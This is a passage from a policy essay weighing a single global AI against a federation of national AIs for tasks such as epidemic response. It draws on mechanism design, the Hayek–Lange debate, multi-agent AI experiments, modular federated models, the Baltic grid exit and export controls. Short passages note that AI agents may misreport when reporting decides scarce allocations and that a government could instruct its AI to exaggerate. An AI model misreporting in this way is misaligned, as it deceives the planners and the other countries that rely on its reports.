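However, the payments to the three countries total about 162, for cuts that cost 56, and somebody has to supply that money. If the coordinator recovered it by charging the countries according to their own reports, they would have a reason to lie again. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the method's main drawback is that payments generally do not match the cost of the project.

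A later version, by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, does balance the budget. It makes honesty the best choice on average, given what each participant expects of the others, instead of the best choice whatever the others do. But some participants would then be better off staying out, so the scheme works only if participation is compulsory. This gives an advantage to a single global AI backed by an authority that can compel governments to pay, since a federation whose members can leave could not rely on the scheme.

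Vetoes make the federation's problem worse. If participation is voluntary and a public project needs everyone's consent, the probability that the group funds it approaches zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows that all could gain. The Academy suggests that this may help explain why English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes much earlier than French ones, which required unanimity. A federation could decide by majority vote, but this would bind countries that disagree. It could also begin with a small group of willing members, but other countries would then benefit without paying.

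Payments are unsuitable for some tasks because governments would object to the richest buyer getting the most. If a coordinator divides scarce vaccine doses according to reported need, every country has a reason to overstate its need. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) measures how much a planner loses by believing such reports, and how much of that loss it can recover with a rule that makes honesty worthwhile. The room for exaggeration was greatest when supplies were moderate. The coordinator would need to be most careful midway through a vaccination campaign, when there are enough doses to compete for but not enough for everyone.

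National AIs might do the reporting themselves. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies AI agents whose reports decide which of them get scarce places, and combines spot checks with payments like those Groves devised. But agents may not tell the truth even when the rules reward it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), whether AI agents bid honestly in an auction that rewards honesty depended on the model. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that people make similar mistakes because they distrust the rules or fail to see that honesty is in their interest. A government could also instruct its AI to exaggerate.

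### Hayek, Lange and faster computers

Economists argued about most of this long before anyone proposed an AI planner. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist economy could not plan rationally, because factories and machines would have no market prices without private ownership. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would start with a guess, raise the price of anything in short supply, and lower the price of anything in surplus. The coordinator in the emissions example followed Lange's procedure.

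Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that planners had misunderstood the economic problem. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if one mind had all the relevant facts, but they are always scattered among many people, such as a shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty or a manager who knows of an idle machine. Statistics lose such details because they lump together things that differ in quality and location. Hayek concluded that decisions depending on these details should be left to the "man on the spot."

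That person still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. If tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal, its price rises, and users economize without knowing the cause. Hayek compared the price system to telecommunications. He and Lange could therefore both have approved of using a price to send information, as in the emissions example, but they disagreed about whether a board could set prices well for a whole economy whose circumstances changed every day.

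Almost thirty years after the original exchange, Lange said that computers had made the reply to Hayek much simpler. He argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, while markets took time and caused booms and slumps. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer. He also thought that markets were a poor guide to long-term investment, because current prices reflect current conditions, which large investments change. This argument is somewhat persuasive for planetary tasks, because a vaccine factory built for the next pandemic may have no customers until the pandemic starts.

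Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both of the obstacles to central planning. It can turn know-how that people once kept in their heads into data that a headquarters can store and copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more data. In their model, λ is how much coordination multiplies the value of a local manager's effort, and α is the fraction of that value the manager could achieve without headquarters. There are N managers, and headquarters can process information about K of them. If local knowledge can move to the centre, central control is certain to be better when

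λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

In a model with thirty managers, each with an α of one half, λ must exceed about 4.6 for central control to be better if headquarters can process information about only ten of them. If AI allows headquarters to process information about all thirty, λ need only exceed about 1.5. But where local knowledge cannot be transferred to headquarters, leaving control with the managers is better in the model.

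In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The example is useful partly because it shows how countries differ from shops. A shop's sales data come from its till, and its manager works for headquarters, whereas a health ministry decides what to report and answers to its own government.

Some knowledge may also be out of reach because it does not exist yet. The emissions example assumed that each country knows its own cost formula, but a factory manager may not know what a further cut would cost until a price gives the factory a reason to find out. AI weakens Hayek's complaint about statistics, since it can read individual records, photographs and reports instead of averages. But in a 2023 commentary in Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that even an all-powerful language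 model could cope with the kind of dispersed knowledge Hayek described. The first weeks of a new epidemic also leave little data, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in such rare situations, though they expect that advantage to shrink.

AI can also spread expertise from the center to local people. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that headquarters often has know-how of its own, which AI could make available locally. A restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a large chain does. By the same reasoning, a small country's health ministry could run epidemic models that once required a large foreign institute, and would need less central direction. Goldfarb's argument depends on wide access to AI, which suppliers can restrict.

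Simulations have not settled whether planning works better with pooled or divided knowledge. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a computer planner with two simulated markets in an artificial economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average loss, a score combining unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, was 0.10, against 0.31 and 0.27 for the markets. But Fernández Salguero showed that the design favored the planner. There were only 140 firms for the 150 sectors, and in a typical run about 41 percent of sectors had no firm. The program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. It also gave the planner the full table of which industries supply which others, so the planner didn't have to collect the knowledge that Hayek thought no central authority could gather.

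## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

Nobody can yet test a global AI against a federation of national ones, but researchers can give the same job to one AI agent and to a team, then compare the results. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine. The most systematic comparison is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026; first version December 2025). It covers 260 configurations, which combine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five ways of organizing agents, on six benchmarks (sets of test tasks). Every configuration had the same tools and about the same limit on total reasoning, so the members of a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

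The table shows results for four of the five arrangements on three benchmarks. Team results are percentage changes from the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Arrangement | Closest planetary design | Financial analysis | Web search | Sequential planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Single global AI | 34.9% | 31.8% | 56.8% |
| Independent agents, with nobody comparing their answers | National systems that don't communicate | +57% | −35% | −70% |
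| Decentralized team, whose agents debate as equals | Federation without a coordinator | +74.5% | +9.2% | −41.5% |
| Team with an orchestrator, which assigns work and combines the results | Federation with a common coordinator | +80.8% | +0.2% | −50.3% |

The fifth arrangement, a hybrid, had an orchestrator and let the agents talk to one another. It took about 44 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent. Overall it beat the independent agents but did slightly worse than the decentralized and orchestrated teams.

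The financial questions divided naturally, since one agent could read the regulatory news about a merger while a second searched company filings and a third looked at operations. The planning tasks, which involved making objects in the game Minecraft, did not divide naturally. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see, so only the third had necessary work. The messages between them also used up budget that a single agent would have used for thinking.

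Searching hospital records in thirty countries for a new disease resembles the merger question. Planning a spacecraft's route to an asteroid is more like building the wall, because each maneuver depends on the one before. The poor planning scores are a reason not to split up such a task, but they aren't evidence against a federation, which could give the whole route to one member's AI.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with planetary designs is that all the agents in a team worked for the same owner. By the definitions used so far, even the orchestrated team is a small version of a single global AI, with many copies under one authority. A global AI could organize itself as a team whenever that worked better. The experiments are therefore evidence about how to divide work, and only indirectly about who should control it.

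### Errors and falling returns

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much coordination failures multiplied errors. On a scale where a single agent scores 1, independent agents scored 17.2, decentralized teams 7.8 and orchestrated teams 4.4. The independent agents could not catch one another's mistakes, but an orchestrator could check its team's answers before combining them.

The 17.2 is the researchers' estimate of extra computational work, based on records of each run, and does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. Across all six benchmarks, independent agents failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed. Orchestrated teams failed about 54%, almost the same as single agents. Checking mostly protected a team from the harm of splitting up the work.

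Teams also helped less as single agents got better. Once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks in a benchmark, adding more agents was unlikely to help. In 15 of 16 further comparisons on software and computer-administration tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help. Kim and colleagues describe it as a practical rule for choosing between a single agent and a team, not a universal principle.

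They were right to be cautious. The 45% figure is the single-agent score at which a small estimated benefit from extra agents is cancelled out by an estimated penalty that grows with that score. The benefit was too small to distinguish from zero, and the penalty was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for their results coming from only six benchmarks. A government couldn't apply the rule anyway, because nobody knows what percentage of pandemics a single AI could manage.

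The full statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance among configurations held back for testing (R² = 0.373). An earlier version of the study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, covered four benchmarks and reported an R² of 0.513, so the fit got worse as the tasks became more varied. The final model still picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. But when the researchers tried three newer AI models on web search, the statistical model wrongly predicted for each one that the hybrid would be best.

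### Talking or just trying again?

A team may beat a single agent simply because it makes more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see how often this happened. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a model that answered once, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take a majority vote.

In one of the studies, a model answering once was right 67.0% of the time on average. A simple vote on five agents' initial answers was right 74.7% of the time, but debating lowered the group's accuracy to 71.5%.

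Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose a round of discussion corrects 20% of the wrong agents but leads 10% of the right ones to abandon their answer. If half the agents start out right, the share rises to 55%. If 80% start out right, it falls to 76%, because discussion corrects 4% of all the agents and misleads 8%. The break-even point is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. This is one explanation for why returns fall as agents improve, though the threshold depends on how easily the agents change their minds.

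Discussion helps more when agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proved that if every agent has the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer, although it may help the agents think. National AIs with private hospital records would have new information to share. But agents must also share their evidence and interpret it correctly. In an experiment that split the evidence between agents running on an open-weight model, the debating team did worse than random guessing on four-choice questions.

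### Results with newer models

Much stronger models have appeared since Kim and colleagues ran their main tests. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 a job close to a planetary task. The models planned electricity systems in the United States, South Africa, Mexico and Brazil under fixed limits on carbon emissions. Each model worked on ten scenarios twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of specialists. All forty runs produced a plan that met the limit, and the single agent's plan and the team's never differed in annual cost by more than 0.3%.

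That is a near tie, but the agents had limited room to differ. They set the bounds for each design, and conventional software then calculated the cheapest investments within those bounds. The countries also didn't have to bargain with each other.

Teams have a clearer advantage in speed. In *RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents control groups of robot arms, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 27 to 29 tasks whether it worked as a single agent or in one of three kinds of team. But within six hours, the teams had finished 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent 14. With the largest groups of arms, the median task took the single agent 22 hours and a hierarchical team 5.5 hours. Saving that much time could matter a great deal in an epidemic.

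The teams were faster but used more computing. A system that created helpers only when there was work to share used roughly half as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) as the hierarchical team, and was only slightly slower. This somewhat supports systems that join up when a task requires it instead of staying in constant contact.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in customer service, mostly with smaller models. Over about 7,950 simulated conversations, an orchestrated team scored an average of 28 percentage points lower than a single agent. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a team would help, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Flaws in this particular team may explain some of the gap. Its orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the available tools, and its database agent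 failed to carry out record changes exactly as ordered about three quarters of the time. Changing the AI that played the customer also turned one tie into a 10-point win for the team.

Teams sometimes beat a single agent when both have the same amount of money to spend. In *SwarmBench* (2026), an orchestrator with a set of helpers did so on three of four tasks.

Larger teams may need a different design. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their small teams projects about 157 turns per task for ten agents, which would make a federation of thirty look impractical. But the system in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) kept improving up to 128 agents. Its agents publish findings in a shared database and cite the ones they find useful, without anyone assigning the work. When agents dropped out, the system also performed better than a rival that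 routed every result through one coordinator. The rival's score fell by more than half at a dropout rate of 0.2.

### The case for different minds

Most of these experiments score agents on questions with known answers, but in scientific discovery nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that diverse groups of AIs are more likely to make major breakthroughs than a single superintelligent system.

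Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a diverse group tries more ideas and is slower to settle on a wrong one. It can also let some members pursue unlikely ideas while others check the evidence, which is hard for one researcher to do alone. They draw on mathematical models of research communities and on cases such as the stomach ulcer. For decades, most researchers blamed ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few dissenters kept working on the bacterial theory and turned out to be right.

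Copies of one model probably do not provide enough diversity, because a model that criticizes its own work will probably miss whatever its training data lacked. Random variation and different instructions help a little, but models with different training data or internal designs are less likely to make the same mistakes. This is an argument for using varied models, and national control is only one way to get them. Thirty national copies of one open-weight model would share its flaws and add little diversity, whereas a single owner could assemble very different models.

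Independence matters more to their argument that, in a hierarchy, a cautious AI manager might stop work on an unlikely idea before anyone had tested it properly, whereas separate groups can keep going. In a federation, one country could use its own laboratories and money to continue developing a vaccine that the coordinator thought unpromising.

The evidence for this comes from human science and formal models, not from tests of AI teams. Kim and colleagues ran a small early test with 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on web search. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Without one, they scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attributed mostly to the stronger model. Looking up facts is a poor test of creativity, so these results don't refute the argument. But they make it harder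 to accept Singer and Garzino Demo's other claim that the overhead of coordination among AIs is often negligible.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), considers whether groups of human-level AIs could together become superintelligent, meaning more capable than large human organizations. Such a group might work like a market, with agents responding to prices and auctions. It might also have a central planner. Human organizations need layers of managers because a chief executive can't talk to every employee, but an AI executive could. If so, central coordination might work at a much larger scale for AIs than for people.

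Genewein and colleagues ask in which situations each form would arise, without predicting that either will win. They also leave open whether a group of identical models can achieve more than its members could separately. They think today's AI groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialization. The robot-arm results fit this view, since the teams finished about the same number of tasks but did so faster.

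### One owner and one goal

In the experiments above, the agents on a team had the same task and answered to the same people. National AIs would answer to different governments, which might all want an epidemic to end but disagree about whose factories should close. Unlike an orchestrator in a laboratory, a federation's coordinator also couldn't reassign a member country that performs badly.

A common goal does not guarantee cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports on eight language models told to help one another in a setting where helping had no downside for the helper. The more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Clear protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the necessary skill, while small rewards for sharing worked on models that could help but didn't. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding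 agents lost nearly half their capability when two had to share a job. National AIs would probably also come from different developers, and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that fixed communication protocols are too rigid for agents that must work together in varied real-world situations.

All this suggests that the experiments make a federation look better than it would be in practice, but in other ways they do the same for a single global AI. The single agent had access to everything it needed, whereas a real global AI would have only the records that governments agreed to hand over. Matching the computing budgets is fair if one owner is deciding how to spend its money, but less so if thirty countries already have their own systems and would rather pay for extra messages than give up their data. A more realistic test would give each agent a different owner, private information and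 the option to leave, and would let the single agent see only what those owners agreed to release.

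## How national systems could join for a task and separate again

National systems that had worked together on an epidemic for a year would be harder to separate than the AI agents in laboratory tests, which have nothing to undo when a test ends. Their governments might have copied one another's records, trained a model together or come to rely on computers in another country. How hard it would be to leave depends mostly on which of these things they had done.

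| Layer | What members exchange | What remains national | What leaving requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and standards | Warnings, forecasts and requests in a common format | Data, models, computers and decisions | Ending the messages and finding other sources of warning |
| Shared data | Copies of records, or answers to questions about them | The original records | Stopping new transfers and getting others to delete their copies |
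| Jointly trained model | Changes to a model, or separately trained parts of it | The training data | A copy of the model that works without the group |
| Shared computing power | Time on machines that may be abroad | Whatever each member runs at home | Enough other machines to take over |
| Joint authority | Permission for a common body to give orders or spend money | Any powers members have not handed over | Taking the powers back, with staff who can still use them |

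National systems are least tied to one another when they cooperate by exchanging messages. O'Reilly's *AI Sovereignty and the Architecture of Participation* favors open protocols, which let AI agents from different suppliers work together, over having each country build its own competitor to the leading models. A country that leaves can keep using an open protocol with other partners, but it loses the other members' warnings. It might then mistake a new outbreak at home for normal variation, as in the earlier pneumonia example.

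Shared data is harder to take back because others may have copied it. García-Herrero and Dutta point to data compacts, such as Japan's Data Free Flow with Trust framework, that let data cross borders while the country of origin keeps its rights over them. Those rights are of little use if the country can't check what its partners have stored. Keeping the records at home and letting partners query them is safer. A foreign system could query how many people under 40 entered hospital this week and receive only the number, so a departing country would have little to retrieve.

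### Training a model together

Federated learning lets several parties train one model without pooling their data. A coordinator sends everyone the same model. Each party trains it on its own records and returns the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The coordinator combines the changes and sends out the updated model for another round.

Suppose three countries train a shared model on 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 patient records, without sending any records across a border. Their training would change one parameter by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1 respectively. If the coordinator weights each country's change by its number of records, the combined change is −0.01.

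Removing a country's contribution later is difficult. Without the first country, the change in that round would have been about −0.033, and the second round would have started from a different model. After hundreds of rounds, the coordinator can't simply subtract what the first country added. The surest remedy is to retrain from the last version before the country joined. The departing country can keep a copy of the joint model if the agreement allows it.

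Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) report in *FlexOlmo* that developers have made little use of federated learning for language models. The parties must synchronize their training, which is expensive, and the resulting models tend to perform worse. The updates they share can also leak private information. One safeguard is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result.

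Shi and colleagues designed the language model FlexOlmo so that data owners could withdraw. Each owner copies part of the same public model and trains the copy on private data, with the original frozen alongside. The new module therefore learns to work with the public model. Because every module learns to work with the same model, the modules can also work with one another, even though their owners never train together.

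Each module comes with a list of numbers representing the kind of text it handles best. A component called the router uses these lists to choose four modules for each token of text. The group adds a member by adding its module and list, and removes the member by deleting both, which requires no further training.

Shi and colleagues tested the design with a 7-billion-parameter public model and seven modules trained on news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. These datasets stood in for private ones. Across 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4 and the combined model 52.4, a rise of about 24 percent. The abstract gives an average gain of 41 percent, which doesn't match these figures. The best earlier method of merging separately trained models reached 47.6.

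A smaller version, with the public model and three other modules, gives an idea of how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart. It scored 47.8. A conventional model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but training it took about twice as much computing. When the conventional model was limited to the same amount of computing as the modular one, it got through only half the data and scored 46.3. A modular version without the coordination step scored only 38.8, not far above the public model's 36.9.

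The researchers also removed the news module from the full model. Its news writing got worse, as they expected, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. A federation built this way could lose one member's module and keep working. The departing member might lose more, because none of the seven specialist models averaged above 41.8 on its own. A country that left with only its own specialist would give up most of what the group had gained.

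National datasets would probably behave differently from these seven, which cover separate subjects. Hospital records from thirty countries, for example, would overlap heavily, so removing one country's module might do less damage, but routing between the modules would be harder. Each module also depends on the public model its owner trained it with, so if the group moved to a better public model, every member would have to retrain its module.

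### What a member cannot take back

Deleting a module from a joint model ends its influence on the model's future answers. But any copies that other members have already made remain, and these may reveal some of the data the module was trained on.

Shi and colleagues measured this risk with 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it generate ten continuations. If any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original, they counted the document as extracted. They extracted 1.6 percent of the documents from the specialist mathematics model and 0.7 percent from the combined model. The public model, which had not been trained on the data, still reproduced 0.1 percent, apparently because some text is easy to predict.

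These rates are probably higher than those for the other datasets, since the mathematics set was the smallest and the model had gone through it three times. A newspaper might accept rates this low, but a health ministry might not, because 0.7 percent of 10,000 patient files is 70 patients. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data, and each member could decide whether to use it.

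A former partner may not need the module at all if it has used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026, Anthropic reported close to 200 million exchanges in which it suspected Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, of distilling its Claude models, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, crediting changes to the architecture.

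Safeguards can make further distillation harder, but they can't remove what another model has already learned. Distillation would also be harder to detect in a federation, because members would have good reasons to send one another's systems millions of questions. An agreement could forbid training on the answers, though inspectors would struggle to prove a violation.

Members would not always want their knowledge back. If one country's records helped the others find a vaccine, asking them to forget how to make it would make no sense. But a government deciding what to share should assume that leaving will stop future access and that the others will permanently keep much of what it has shared.

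### How the Baltic states left the Russian grid

In February 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left a shared electricity system on which their hospitals and factories constantly relied. Until then, their grids had run in step with those of Russia and Belarus under an agreement called BRELL, after the five countries' initials.

In a synchronized grid, all the generators run at the same electrical frequency, about 50 cycles a second in Europe. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls across the whole grid, and if it falls far enough, equipment shuts down. The Baltic states depended on the Russian-controlled system to help keep the frequency stable. To leave, they had to be able to keep it stable themselves and then match the frequency of another grid.

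The Baltic states first declared leaving the grid they shared with Russia a strategic priority in 2007, and by 2018 they had a plan to join the continental European grid through Poland, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Baltic states cut energy ties with Russia, but new risks emerge*. Systematic preparation began in 2009 and came to include dozens of projects in four countries, according to bb.lv's *How the Baltic States Survived the First Year After Disconnecting from BRELL* (2026). The European Commission paid for much of the work. In July 2024, the Baltic grid operators told the Russian operator that they would not extend their agreement beyond February 7, 2025 (Council of the EU, 2025).

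The operators disconnected at 09:09 on February 8, according to *In one heartbeat with Europe*, an account by Latvia's grid operator, AST. The three countries then ran in island mode, relying entirely on their own power stations. This was a planned test of whether they could hold the frequency and voltage steady without help, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia successfully disconnected from the Russian electricity grid* (2025). They connected to continental Europe's grid at 14:05 the next day, according to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators.

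The Baltic states had run their power grids alone for about 29 hours without a blackout. The continental operators still treated the connection as a trial. They confirmed only in November 2025 that the three Baltic operators met the main technical requirements for a permanent one, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Energy (2025).

The separation took little more than a day but depended on about sixteen years of systematic work. An emergency can shorten the last step but not the preparation. Ukraine joined the continental grid within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but it had been preparing since 2017 (FREE Policy Briefs, 2025).

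The Baltic states exchanged one dependence for another they preferred, and now rely on the link through Poland. Recent damage to cables in the Baltic Sea has worried their governments. PSE, the Polish grid operator, says preparations for another link to Lithuania are under way.

Leaving a shared AI would be easier than leaving a shared power grid in one way, since a government can copy software but not a power station, but it could be harder in other ways. Grid engineers know which quantities they must keep stable, while a shared AI might do thousands of small jobs in tax offices and hospitals, including some that the ministers who decide to leave don't know about. García-Herrero and Dutta argue that by the time policymakers notice a dependence on AI, it is usually already embedded in code, contracts and purchasing systems.

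### When the supplier chooses the date

The Baltic states chose when to leave, but a country that depends on foreign computing power may not have that choice, because the supplier or the supplier's government can end the arrangement first.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department extended its controls on advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent out computing power. The rule applies to data centres anywhere that use the covered chips to provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Linked data centres count as one. Chips installed years ago can fall under the rule if the operator starts using them for such customers.

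The threshold is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Shi and colleagues trained FlexOlmo's public model on 512 H100s in three days. A company could therefore train a small model without crossing the threshold, but flagship models now have trillions of parameters.

The department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A customer could have followed that advice and still lost access when the department changed its position.

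The Chinese developer Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it uses for training, mostly from overseas providers. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported in The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That might delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until about mid-2027. One source said the capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall.

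That estimate describes a complete cut-off, which may not happen. The department will consider licences case by case, and some existing operators have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot can also keep running its existing models. The immediate damage is to its ability to make new ones, so a country in the same position might get through one epidemic with the AI it has but fall behind over several years.

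Other Chinese developers, including Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) and DeepSeek, have prepared more by working with Huawei to build systems around Chinese chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that developers who have already adapted to these chips would have a head start. He expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could later make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

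A supplier can also withdraw a finished model, and much faster. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order that led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on June 12. The government lifted the order on June 30, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A few days earlier, it had let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Most businesses may be able to tolerate an eighteen-day interruption, but an epidemic whose cases double every six days grows eightfold in that time.

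### How much spare capacity?

García-Herrero and Dutta compare the reserve a country needs to a spare wheel, which gets the driver to the next exit but doesn't replace the car. The size of the reserve depends on which work must continue and how many countries might need it at once.

Suppose each of ten countries normally uses 100 units of computing, needs at least 30 to operate safely, and has 10 of its own. A country that lost its supplier would need 20 more. A shared reserve of 40 would cover any two countries in that position. If all ten depended on the same supplier and lost it together, the reserve would give each only 4 units, for a total of 14, and they would need a reserve of 200 to reach 30. Pooling saves a lot of money when members face separate risks, but much less when one government can cut them all off at once.

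The EU already pools computing through EuroHPC, which buys and runs supercomputers with money from the EU, its member states and private partners. The machines include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany, and members negotiate the rules for access. A planned tier of much larger AI centres was still at an early stage at the beginning of 2026. Shared access helps a country that loses an outside supplier, but it helps less if the country leaves the group, unless one of the machines is on its territory or the agreement guarantees access for a time afterwards.

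The files of an open-weight model are therefore not enough on their own. O'Reilly compares open weights to a drug patent and data centres to the laboratory that makes the drug, and writes that "open weights running on three companies' servers is not sovereignty." A government can adapt a model fairly quickly, but building data centres and the power supply to run them takes years.

García-Herrero and Dutta acknowledge that a member with enough computing of its own would have a reason to keep it out of the common pool while still benefiting from the group's bargaining power. They do not say what would hold the coalition together if that happened.

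### A centre too weak or too strong

Federations of states have long faced this problem. Members ignore a centre that is too weak and leave the work to one another, but a centre that is too strong takes over. In *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) call these the two fundamental dilemmas of federalism and argue that easing one makes the other worse. De Figueiredo (2005) argues in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* that the rules last only if the centre and the members each have reasons to obey them.

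*Self-Enforcing Federalism*, a 1997 draft by de Figueiredo and Weingast, begins with a group that has no centre. Members contribute to a common project and share the benefits equally. If anyone fails to contribute, everyone stops for good. Suppose each contribution costs 1 and produces benefits worth 1.5, and each member values next year's benefits at 60 percent of this year's. If everyone contributes every year, each member's net benefit is worth 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.18 and so on, for a total of 1.25.

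In a group of six, a member that contributes nothing while the others do receives 1.5 × 5/6, or 1.25, and then nothing afterwards. That is the same as it would get by cooperating, so it has no reason to cheat. In a group of ten, cheating brings 1.35, so cooperation collapses. If members were more patient and valued next year's benefits at 70 percent of this year's, cooperation could last in a group of any size. But governments facing an election may not be that patient, and they can't always see who has cheated.

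A centre can solve this by checking contributions and fining members that don't pay. If it catches half of them, the fine must be more than 2 to deter a member that would save 1 by not paying. But the centre may keep some of the contributions and fines for itself, or fine members that have done nothing wrong. Members can protect themselves by stopping their payments or leaving.

That protection weakens as leaving gets more expensive. Suppose leaving would cost a member 4 in new computers and staff, and the member values each year's benefits at 90 percent of the previous year's. It would tolerate losing up to 0.4 a year by staying, because 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 and so on adds up to 4. If leaving cost only 1, it would tolerate losing at most 0.1 a year. In the model, the centre exploits this by giving worse terms to the members that find it hardest to leave.

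de Figueiredo and Weingast also found that members with high exit costs would want a weaker centre from the start, even though it would produce less. And if the centre sets up the federation itself, instead of the members designing it together, it can keep more of the gains. A group of countries joining an AI network that Washington or Beijing had designed would have reason to worry about that result.

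The trade-off partly assumes that giving the centre more power always makes it both more productive and harder to leave. That seems right for authority. A coordinator that can order national AIs to close ports might contain an epidemic faster, but ministries that stop making such decisions would gradually lose the ability to make them. The assumption is less true of some technical layers. FlexOlmo improved when its designers added modules, and they could still remove one without retraining the rest. A federation can therefore ease the trade-off by sharing more through layers that are easy to separate and less through joint command. Shared off-switches and divided model weights can also limit a centre.

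### Conditions for real separability

A member that loses the common service needs a reserve that lasts until a replacement is working. If the replacement takes 12 weeks and the agreement guarantees 4 weeks' notice, the member needs an 8-week reserve. It should be cautious about counting on the notice. The November chip rule gave existing operators 90 days, but the June order left Anthropic's customers with almost no time.

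Besides machines, the reserve must include up-to-date copies of the models and data each member would use, in formats its own systems can read, along with the legal right to run them. Each member also needs people who have done the work recently. Open standards would help it find new partners, much as the Baltic states had another grid to join.

The Baltic test of isolated operation suggests a way to check this. Once a year, each national AI could disconnect from the federation for a day while hospitals and border posts kept working normally. If a country had forgotten that it depended on a foreign login service, it would find out through a few hours of disruption instead of a disaster. The other members could check on the same day whether they could manage without that country. Repeated tests might also show whether the systems had begun to merge without anyone planning it.

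Authority is easier to recover if it expires. Members could give a coordinator power over vaccine shipments for six months, after which the power would lapse unless they renewed it. If members instead had to vote to take it back, a few that benefited from the arrangement could block the others.

Leaving should sometimes carry obligations. A country that promised the backup spacecraft for an asteroid mission could ruin the plan by withdrawing a month before launch. An agreement could let it leave but require it to hand over the spacecraft or pay a penalty that everyone had accepted beforehand. Setting these terms in advance would discourage members from leaving on a whim and give the centre no excuse to invent new charges.

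Even under identical rules, some members would be freer to leave than others. Germany could replace a lost service far more easily than Malawi, and in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model the centre would therefore offer Malawi worse terms. A common reserve would do more to correct this inequality if the members with the least computing of their own had first claim on it.

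## How errors and breakdowns spread in each architecture

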